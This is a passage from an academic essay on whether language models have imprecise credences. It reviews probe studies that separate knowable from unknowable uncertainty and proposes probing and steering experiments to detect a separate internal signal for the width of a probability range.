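If a model's credence had a width, its activations should contain information about uncertainty beyond a single level of confidence. Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) found early evidence of this in *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*. They distinguished two kinds of uncertainty. A model that is unsure of the next word after "Vänern is the largest lake in" lacks knowledge, because only one continuation is correct, but no amount of knowledge would settle which of many possible words follows "Vänern is".

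They measured uncertainty by entropy, which is 2 bits for four equally likely tokens and 3 bits for eight. They collected places in Wikipedia articles where a small model, LLaMA 7B, had an entropy of 2 to 3 bits, and ran a much larger model from the same family on the same text. If the larger model was nearly certain, they counted the next token as knowable. If its entropy was also 2 to 3 bits, they counted the token as unknowable. They then trained probes to distinguish the two groups using only the small model's activations.

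With the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA as the larger model, the probe had an AUROC of 0.93, against 0.54 for the best guess from the small model's entropy. The same probe scored 0.79 on computer code and 0.88 on questions and answers from Stack Exchange, so it hadn't just learned patterns specific to Wikipedia. These tests left out borderline cases, and including them lowered accuracy from 85 percent to about 75 percent. The labels are also only approximate, because the larger model lacks some knowledge too.

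They also tried a method that required no training. They showed the model the text with one of its own guesses filled in, as if it came from another document, and then showed it the original text again. They expected a model that lacked knowledge to copy the guess, and a model facing an open choice to ignore it. The method had some success with LLaMA 7B, with AUROCs of 0.68 to 0.71, but failed on the Pythia models.

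The result shows that two cases with about the same uncertainty can look different inside a model, which gives researchers a reason to look for a second signal behind a reported range. It doesn't show that any credence is imprecise, because copying the guess is a sign of low resilience, which an agent with exact credences can also have.

*Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) sorts whole questions instead of tokens. It gives four small open models 100 factual questions with verifiable answers, which they should answer correctly, and 100 "unknowable" ones about invented people, fictional diseases, fabricated citations and future events, on which they should abstain. This is a sensible test for fabrication, but the unknowable group mixes questions that have no right answer, such as those about fictional diseases, with questions that have no answer yet, such as whether the restaurant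 will survive. An agent can still have a precise or imprecise credence about the restaurant, and an internal signal that marked both kinds of question as unknowable would not show how wide that credence is.

### One signal or two

Suppose a model reports 30 to 60 percent for the restaurant. It may have a single internal value of about 45 percent and have learned to subtract and add 15 points to produce the range. Even if the learned amount shrank near 0 and 100 percent, there would still be only one signal. Alternatively, the model may have two separable signals, one for the position of the range and one for its width.

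A researcher could find out by adapting Kumaran's method, but would have to change it. Suppose, as in the earlier example about wording, that midpoints vary across claims with a standard deviation of 25 points and widths with a standard deviation of 5. The lower and upper figures then have a correlation of 0.98, so a direction built from high and low values of the lower figure would almost coincide with one built the same way from the upper figure, as Kumaran's two directions did in Gemma 3.

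A better test would compare cases whose probability ranges have the same midpoint but different widths, such as the crate of tulip bulbs recorded as 50 red and 50 white and the crate with no records. The researcher would ask for the lower and upper figures in separate sessions, because in a single reply the activations behind the second figure already contain information about the first. The activations should come from the end of the description, before the prompt specifies which figure to give.

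Researchers could then test whether a probe trained on the crates predicts the reported width. It would have to do better than a formula based on the midpoint, since a single signal could produce wide ranges near 50 percent and narrow ones near 0 and 100 percent. It would also have to work on descriptions of restaurants that contain no numbers and vary in how much evidence they give. Otherwise it might only be detecting phrases such as "no records".

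Steering would test whether the model uses the signal. The width direction is the average of the activations for wide ranges minus the average for narrow ones, after removing any overlap with the direction for the midpoint. The table shows what three models that start at "30 to 60 percent" might do. The last column gives the most that each would pay, in points, for tickets that return 100 points if the restaurant survives and if it closes:

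| Model | Range after a push to the midpoint | Range after a push to the width | Buying prices after a push to the width |
|---|---|---|---|
| One signal and a learned amount | 40 to 70 | 30 to 60 | 45 and 55 |
| Two signals, but width affects only what it says | 40 to 70 | 20 to 70 | 45 and 55 |
| Two signals, and width also affects its bets | 40 to 70 | 20 to 70 | 20 and 30 |

Only the model in the last row uses the width as an imprecise credence would require, at least if it bets cautiously. Its prices would have been 30 and 40 before the push. The model in the second row has an internal signal for width, but it controls only the model's verbal reports.

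Even if a second signal affected bets, it could be general caution. The researcher could check by telling the model to be careful without changing the evidence. If this moved the activations along the width direction as much as removing the records did, the direction would represent caution rather than the state of the evidence.

Kumaran's results suggest another possibility. The lower figure might reflect how ready the model is to assert that the restaurant will survive, and the upper figure how reluctant it is to assert that it will close. This would fit Yang and colleagues' finding that models' answers usually had the highest lower probability. The researcher could add a second phase in which the model asserts survival, asserts closure or declines. Both readiness and an imprecise credence could link the lower figure to asserting survival and the upper figure to asserting closure. To tell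 them apart, the prompt could raise the penalty for a mistake before asking for the figures. A model reporting its readiness would then widen its range by lowering the first figure and raising the second, although it had learned nothing new about the restaurant. On the standard theory, an imprecise credence would keep the same width.
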